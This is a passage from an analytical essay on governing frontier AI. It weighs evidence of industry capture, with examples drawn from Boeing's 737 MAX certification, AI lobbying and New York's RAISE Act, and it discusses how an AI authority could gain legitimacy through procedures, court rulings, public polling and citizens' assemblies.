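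Stigler thought the oil industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash as with a quota, but it would have had to share the cash with every new refiner, whereas a quota could be limited to existing ones. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of rivals. America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new major airline since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

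Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations got licensing laws earlier, and acknowledged that the results were "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket, which is published by a University of Chicago centre named after him, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler also thought researchers should work out a regulation's purpose by looking at who gained from it. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and his colleague David Moss reject this method because almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they compare the method to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son arguing with his father days before the father was murdered, the police should investigate the son, but the argument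 alone isn't enough to convict him.

Their test has three parts. Anyone alleging capture must give a falsifiable description of the public interest. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. And the industry must have intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Some famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a client against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. His letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

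Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the regulation. People who complain of capture often want abolition, which is the right remedy only for some cases of strong capture.

The first part of the test is especially hard to apply to a wicked problem. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. If people disagree about the public interest, a company can present almost any concession as a better balance between safety and innovation, and its critics can call the same concession capture.

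### Seventeen interviews, and what researchers have counted since

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and campaign groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

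| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and remedies people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or supplying its computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to experts and executives | 7 |
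| Media capture | Influence through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, invitations to speak | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The numbers are counts of interviews in which a channel came up, and they don't measure how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none.

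*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) later provided a more direct count, examining 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little sign that companies were using public comments alone to control what regulators know, which fits the interviews, where information overload was mentioned only once. But public comments are the most open channel, and a company that can get a private meeting needs them less.

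Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They looked for 27 patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, and found 249 cases. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. That is evidence of an attempt to persuade, but under the stricter test it would count as capture only if policy had changed in response. One would also expect to find a lot of lobbying in news articles about negotiations and summits.

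### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a much better documented case. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017. *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for AI.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA once chose these employees, and they reported to it. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, Boeing chose and managed them. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for certifying the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

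The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading triggered it repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing let MCAS act at low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing told some FAA staff about the low-speed change, but not the group that decides what pilots must learn. That group left MCAS out of its report on training, and pilots who already flew the 737 needed only a short computer course. Boeing had a financial reason to want this, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

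A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew, but Boeing did not tell the agency. In Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

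The training decision largely meets the strict test, since the public plainly has an interest in pilots knowing about software that can push the nose down, and the training rules left it out. But in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Deceiving officials is not the same as winning them over, so "capture" better describes the arrangements that made the deception easy. Three weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law, with Boeing's support, that pushed the FAA to delegate more. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists about a hazard to the MAX's rudder cables after Boeing objected to a change.

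This was probably weak capture, because hardly anyone would have been safer without the FAA. In the nine years before the first crash, one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled U.S. airline.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each authorised employee individually and give them advisers within the agency. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and managers who pressure authorised employees face penalties. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff decisions.

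An AI licensing agency would have much the same difficulty, since it would probably be short of engineers and rely on developers' own tests.

### Money and the law in New York

AI companies' political spending is good evidence that they intend to influence regulation. Much of it goes through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the November elections at more than $180 million, including money to groups that don't disclose their donors.

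The money supports two opposing networks. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive personally gave $1 million.

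The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most to support in a competitive race also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

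So the spending shows a clear intention to change policy, but the elections provide little evidence of success. Stigler's theory helps explain this, because it applies to losses too small for voters to notice, and by 2026 many voters had noticed AI. Companies may do better on questions that few people follow, such as audit standards. The spending may also have an effect that election results don't show. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says one aim of the spending is to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write a bill, and there would be no record of that decision.

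Bores's law is the closest thing to capture in AI so far. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to changes that removed the prohibition and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

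If the legislature's first version represents the public interest, the law moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry had lobbied for. But Hochul also wanted New York's law to resemble California's, a respectable reason for the changes, and it is hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed. If this was capture, it was weak capture, because the final law still gives New Yorkers more than they had before.

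OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, up 61 per cent from a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. They spent roughly half of that in the first nine months of 2026, which is more than CAISI receives in a year to test models. But the three companies don't all want the same thing, and some favour more oversight, so the total doesn't show which way they moved policy.

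### Opportunities without proof

People have moved between government and industry in both directions. Stan lists Scott Kupor among the vice-chairs of the White House task force that oversees the September accord. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders fund Leading the Future. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of America's testing institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

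These moves create an opportunity for capture, but none is evidence that an official changed a decision to please an employer. They can also work against a company, as when the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI partly because he had worked at Anthropic. A rule against hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models.

Developers also reviewed a draft of the government's unpublished testing framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) lists Meta among the companies the administration invited. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were also pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

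Asking companies to comment on a draft is normal, but nobody else could read this one, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers got anything changed. The earlier cut from 90 days to 30 in the June order is public, and it favoured developers. But President Trump had his own worries about American competitiveness, so proving capture would require evidence that developers had persuaded him.

Under the accord, developers choose and pay their own auditors, so they can pick lenient ones. There are no audits yet that could show whether any developer has done so.

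### Does licensing protect the largest developers?

Critics of licensing often cite Stigler, whose theory predicts that the largest developers should want licences to keep rivals out. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staff member, thought big companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors would bear the same costs.

The evidence for this in AI is fairly thin. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. In one of them, an economist said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Leading the Future, with money from OpenAI's president and some of the industry's richest investors, campaigns for lighter rules. Some opponents of regulation also have their own reasons to warn about capture. A LessWrong post describes *reverse regulatory capture*,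 in which an industry complains of capture to avoid being regulated.

But companies may fight a law and then use it to their advantage once it exists, so their opposition does not prove that licensing would be harmless. Anthropic's support for stricter rules could come from concern about safety, a hope that the rules will hurt its rivals more, or both. The details of a proposal are better evidence than the list of its supporters. New York's law, for example, covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would do little to keep out newcomers.

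Stigler's theory could also explain a law that exempts small companies. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that America's smallest refineries got oil quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input while the largest got 3.8 per cent. Because the theory can explain both a law that burdens small companies and one that exempts them, it is not much help in judging either.

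Other groups may try to capture an AI agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator partly because AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and other well-organised professions, who might press the agency to block useful models in the name of safety. This worry is reasonable for an agency with a broad remit, but less serious if the agency can refuse a model only for a short list of dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, because those professions would have few grounds for demanding a refusal.

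### What is known about the remedies

The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and these auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

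This is a strong reason for a government to assign AI auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Licensing the auditors, as Obernolte and Trahan have proposed, would help less if developers still chose among them. But the experiment changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal. An engineer can catch a dishonest auditor by measuring a chimney again, but an auditor who falsely called a developer's monitoring adequate would be harder to catch, because there is no agreed measurement to repeat.

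Cooling-off periods make officials wait before working for companies they regulated, or before lobbying their old colleagues. Research is mixed on whether the prospect of such jobs makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial markets regulator, found that those who later defended companies against it had generally been tougher while working there, perhaps to show how good they were.

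Officials seem to take such restrictions seriously. Some federal rules apply only above a certain salary, and Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found an unusual number of employees paid just below it. That suggests officials find the restrictions burdensome, though it doesn't show that the restrictions improve decisions. In AI, much of an official's inside knowledge would be out of date after a year's wait, but they would still have their friendships. The wait might also discourage engineers from joining an agency that already pays far less than developers do.

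Public funding stops an authority from depending on the companies it oversees for income. America's Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it regulated, which could switch to another regulator. One of them, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the office's income and failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office two years later. An AI agency that relied on fees from half a dozen developers might depend even more on each of them. A compulsory levy would reduce the risk, because no developer could withdraw its money by choosing a friendlier regulator. Tax funding also carries a risk, because a legislature can underfund the authority, as CAISI's small budget shows.

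A second body can catch what a captured authority misses, but only if it does its own checking. Before the crashes, foreign regulators largely accepted the FAA's work on the MAX and didn't stop the aircraft either. After the second crash they decided for themselves, and China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Britain's AISI can provide this kind of check on CAISI because it tests models itself. METR also has its own access, though Anthropic limits what it can publish.

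The second body might also examine the authority rather than the product. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American government departments, assess whether industry has captured an agency, and a commentary in ProMarket supports the idea. Inspectors general could obtain documents that outsiders never see, such as the White House's draft framework, but they can only recommend changes. In October 2015, three years before the first MAX crash, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA was not overseeing delegated work effectively and lacked a sound way to decide how many staff it needed.

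## Legitimacy: whether those who are bound accept the decision

Even an authority that no company has captured can fail if the people it binds refuse to accept its decisions. In 1987 Congress tried to end a long dispute over where to bury America's nuclear waste. The Department of Energy had been considering sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington State, and Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only two representatives. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill" and fought it for more than two decades. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, when Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate. The government had spent about $15 billion on it, and the country still has no permanent site.

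Congress had the legal power to choose Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste, and engineers had studied the site in great detail, but Nevada never accepted the decision. People who reject a decision can sue, cut off its funding or wait for the next election. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A developer can also train its models in another country, and its customers can download a foreign model.

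People who dislike a decision, or think it wrong, may still abide by it because they believe whoever made it had the right to. An authority with this kind of legitimacy can survive some unpopular decisions and some mistakes.

### A say, good results and fair procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from people having a say, usually through elections. Output legitimacy comes from results, when a government solves problems that people can't solve alone. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the process in between: whether officials work openly, listen to those affected and give reasons.

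Expert authorities usually rely on results to win acceptance. Few people vote for a central banker or an aircraft inspector, but they can see whether prices are stable and whether planes crash. With a wicked problem, people don't agree on what a good result would be. If an AI agency refuses to license five models and no catastrophe follows, its supporters will conclude that it worked, and its critics that it deprived the country of five useful products. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody will find out what the models would have done.

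An agency could still build a record on narrower matters. For instance, it could publish forecasts of how criminals will use each model it approves, and report a year later how accurate the forecasts were. A good record would show that the agency understands misuse, but not that it accepts the right amount of risk, which is what people disagree about most.

Legitimacy through voting is also hard to achieve. Scharpf thought that majority rule works only among people who feel they belong together, because otherwise the minority has little reason to accept losing. Americans may sometimes feel this way about each other, but a global AI authority couldn't count on the people it governs to feel it. An American agency's decisions would also affect billions of people who can't vote in American elections.

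Fair procedure may therefore matter more for AI than for most subjects, since people can recognise it even when they disagree about the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed were more likely to say they kept the law, and this belief mattered more than the risk of being caught. It depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities acted fairly. But Tyler asked about offences such as illegal parking and petty theft, and people may be less willing to accept a fairly made decision if they think it could kill them.

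### How Congress closed its bases

Roberts's example of the military bases shows how a procedure can lead people to acquiesce even when they expect to lose. By the 1980s most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but each defended the ones at home. For about a decade after Congress tightened the rules in 1977, the Pentagon could not close a single major base.

Under the procedure Congress adopted in 1990, the defense secretary published criteria for closing military bases and then a list of bases to close. An independent commission visited bases, held public hearings and could change the list if the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against all of them within 45 days.

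Members of Congress could not trade votes to save an individual base, but a member could vote against the closure list, and tell voters so, without stopping it. In 2005 the House defeated a resolution of disapproval by 324 votes to 85. The five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, closed more than 350 sites, including 97 major bases in the first four rounds and more than 20 in the fifth.

The hearings also affected the decisions. In 2005 the commission took a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine off the Pentagon's closure list. Communities that lost a base could get planning grants and, often, the land.

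Acceptance weakened when politicians seemed to bend the rules. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the list but tried to keep jobs at two large depots in California and Texas by handing the work to private contractors. Republicans accused him of protecting votes for the next year's election, and Congress did not authorise another round until 2001. The 2005 round cost $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion, and Congress turned down the Pentagon's later requests for another round.

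Under Roberts's definitions, this was a complex problem rather than a wicked one, since most people agreed on what was wrong and disagreed about who should suffer for it. An AI commission could copy the all-or-nothing vote by proposing a package of required tests and thresholds. That would make it harder for lobbyists to remove one provision at a time, as they tried with New York's law. But a legislator who doubts that frontier AI is dangerous has no reason to accept any package. The package would also become outdated quickly, since Anthropic and OpenAI would release about two more flagship models in a period as long as the 45 days Congress had to object.

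### Why people put up with the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without asking Congress or the president, and its decisions can put people out of work. In 1977 Congress gave it a mandate to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president can't normally replace them all at once. It announces each decision the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year.

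The Federal Reserve's hardest test came when Paul Volcker, who became chair in 1979, set out to end high inflation. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent, and unemployment rose to 10.8 per cent in late 1982. Farmers blockaded the Fed's headquarters with tractors, and builders mailed it pieces of timber they couldn't sell. Members of Congress threatened to curb its independence but did not. Inflation fell from an average of 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 1983.

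The public tolerated the Fed's policy under Volcker partly because everyone could see the inflation rate it was trying to bring down. An AI agency has no comparable number. It could easily copy the Fed's published decisions, minutes and testimony, and developers would know what to expect if it met on fixed dates and explained each vote. But much of the Fed's openness came after Volcker. It began announcing its decisions promptly only in 1994, so openness can't explain why people put up with him.

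Long, protected terms would be the hardest feature to copy, because of a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026.

### What the Supreme Court left possible

For 90 years Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this for most of them on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom President Trump had dismissed because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The Court ruled that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will.

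An AI licensing commission would almost certainly fall under this rule. According to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court considers executive power to include making binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes the three dissenters' warning that the ruling would also expose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

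The same day, the Court protected the Fed by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that she was entitled to notice and a hearing, and could stay in office while the case continued. The justices based the exception on history, comparing the Fed to the national banks Congress chartered in the republic's early decades. An AI agency would have no obvious precedent that old.

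The Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* is a theory of legitimacy in which officials answer to the president and the president answers to the voters, so an official whom nobody can remove answers to no one. The Court was dismissive of what it called the "promised land of technocratic governance" and, in Scharpf's terms, put input legitimacy ahead of output legitimacy.

This argument is partly persuasive for a wicked problem. Insulating officials makes most sense when people agree on a goal, such as low inflation, and politicians are tempted to sacrifice it for a quick gain before an election. Politicians face plenty of temptation with AI, but people don't agree on the goal, and it would be hard to defend letting commissioners settle it for 14 years. Without that protection, though, a president could dismiss a commissioner for refusing to license a model that the president wanted released. The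 White House removed one of CAISI's directors after four days, which suggests that this is plausible.

Congress could still require votes from both parties before a commission acts, or a minimum number of members present, though the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. It might also protect the head of a body from removal if that body exercises no executive power. An institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify, but one that could block a release would not. If so, Congress can give an AI authority either independence or power, but probably not both. A base-closure commission avoids the problem because it only makes recommendations and the president decides.

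In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The ruling affects how Congress should write the law. Suppose a law required licences for models that pose a "catastrophic risk", and the agency decided that this included mass unemployment. A judge would now decide what the phrase means instead of asking only whether the agency's reading was reasonable.

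Congress can avoid some of these disputes by expressly letting the agency define the term. A judge would then check only that the agency had stayed within its limits and reasoned properly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). WatersTechnology's *Chevron’s absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US* reports that Justice Elena Kagan raised this kind of case at the hearing when she asked about an AI bill full of delegations to agencies. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* recommended an AI agency with explicit but somewhat flexible authority. That is sensible advice, but Congress would have to agree on which questions to hand over, and these are often the ones it couldn't settle.

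An AI agency might have to persuade a jury before it could fine a developer. May and Myers (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, list a 2024 ruling that extended the right to a jury trial to some penalties that agencies had imposed in-house.

### Whom Americans trust to decide

Most Americans would rather have the government overrule the developers than the reverse, but they don't expect the government to regulate well. Poll answers vary with the question. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked who should win a dispute over safety. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the people who run AI companies.

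Anthropic also surveyed the public and published a result unflattering to companies like itself. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports nearly 52,000 respondents, and LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* gives the comparison with independent experts. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* tracks confidence in the government over time.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answer |
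|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | The same | Whom do you trust more to determine whether a model is safe? | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Anthropic | Nearly 52,000 Americans, published 2026 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | Independent experts 43%, AI companies 15% |
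| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide, September 2026 | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Not so much or not at all 74% |
| Pew Research Center | Adults nationwide, February 2026 | How confident are you that the government will regulate AI effectively? | Not too much or not at all 67% |
| Morning Consult | Americans, 2026 | Who can be trusted to use AI responsibly? (trust minus distrust) | AI companies −14, federal government −28 |

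The Morning Consult result, in which the government does worse than the companies, is about using AI. Someone who doesn't want officials to use AI on them may still want officials to regulate it, so the apparent contradiction may not be a real one.

Independent experts score highest, perhaps because the phrase lets people imagine experts they would agree with. An actual panel would probably score lower, because people would know who its members are and where they used to work.

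Verasight found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, 53 and 52 per cent, would give the government the last word. But their confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI varies with the president's party. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70 per cent in 2024, under President Biden, to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 per cent. If presidents can dismiss an AI agency's leaders at will, trust in the agency may shift in the same way whenever the presidency changes party.

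Support for strong powers also depends on what people are told to assume. Verasight found 80 per cent in favour of letting the government block a system "found to pose a risk". In a real dispute, the two sides disagree about whether the system poses a risk. None of these polls included a question about whether people would accept losing a model they use every day.

People outside America trust its government less. In a survey of 25 countries that Pew published in October 2025, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union and 27 per cent for China.

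### Washington against the states

Americans also disagree about whether the federal government or the states have the right to decide. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed these federal efforts to block state laws. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order alone can't do so, but Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one.

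Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a narrower override in June 2026, in the draft bill that would also have licensed auditors. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have "federalized" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national standard. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by the states into a maximum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections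 for Three Years* (2026).

Both sides have a reasonable claim. Developers don't train a separate model for each state, so California's rules in effect bind their products everywhere, including in Texas, whose residents never voted for California's legislators. But Californians elected those legislators, and Congress has passed no comparable law. If Congress overrode the states without replacing their rules, neither Congress nor the states would be setting such rules for developers.

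In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* found that 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead, and 65 per cent thought government had done too little to regulate AI. A national law at least as strict as the states' would be a compromise that satisfies both majorities. The White House would be harder to persuade, because its main objection is that state rules are too burdensome. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, and that few think either party has an advantage on the issue.

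### Secret tests

The federal government's test for frontier models is classified, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that officials could widen or narrow its scope without telling or consulting the public. There are good security reasons to hide the tasks in the test. A realistic hacking test may contain vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, and a precise list of what a model failed to do would show an enemy which attacks the government doesn't yet expect.

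The NSA decides which models are over the threshold, and it has lost public trust through secrecy before. From 2006 a secret court approved its collection of most Americans' phone records, based on a broad reading of a law against terrorism. Judges, some members of Congress and the president knew, but the public found out only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the evidence. The next year a government oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

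The programme had legal approval, expert staff and official oversight, but most of the people it affected had no chance to object. The secrecy of the rule angered many of them more than the secrecy of particular investigations. Congress responded by requiring the government to publish redacted versions of the court's important interpretations of the law, and by having the court hear independent lawyers in significant cases.

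Something similar could work for AI tests. The NSA could keep its tasks secret and publish what kinds of ability it measures, how it sets the threshold, how many models have crossed it and how a developer can object. Outside specialists with security clearance could examine the tasks and report whether they are realistic. The NSA could also publish tasks after a delay, as the Fed does with its transcripts, because a hacking task is much less sensitive once engineers have repaired the flaws it exploits. Attackers would learn a little from these disclosures. But 89 per cent of the adults in Verasight's survey want developers to disclose their safety-test results, and they may not readily accept a government that discloses less.

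### What citizens learn

Roberts feared that citizens would lose touch with problems they left to experts. The 56 per cent who told Verasight that they didn't know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic may be an example. But the figure doesn't show that delegation caused their ignorance, because many people also ignore subjects that experts haven't taken over.

Citizens' assemblies can partly address this problem. Organisers select ordinary people, usually by lot, give them time and expert witnesses, and ask them for recommendations. In 2019 British researchers held two citizens' juries on AI, in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 people each. Over five days the jurors considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave more weight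 to explanations for recruitment and criminal justice. They understood the technical trade-off well enough to weigh it differently in different settings, a distinction missing from many official statements of AI principles.

In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. Neither they nor the British jurors had power to decide, so these exercises show that ordinary people can learn about AI, but not that others would accept their decisions.

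Ireland provides better evidence of that, on abortion, another of Roberts's examples. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on the issue and recommended much more liberal rules than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee largely agreed, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66 per cent to 34. Irish people still disagree about abortion, but the result has held up better than the US Supreme Court's rulings. The referendum probably contributed more to this than the assembly did, since everyone could vote in it.

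Members of a citizens' assembly learn far more from it than everyone else does, and its organisers choose the question and the witnesses. In a survey experiment in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere also found that a citizens' panel could damage support for the political system if politicians then ignored its recommendations. An AI authority that convened an assembly would therefore need to commit beforehand to adopting the recommendations or explaining publicly why it had not. Ireland's abortion referendum came about 18 months after the assembly's first weekend on the subject. That is much too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it may be fast enough for deciding how much risk the public is willing to accept.
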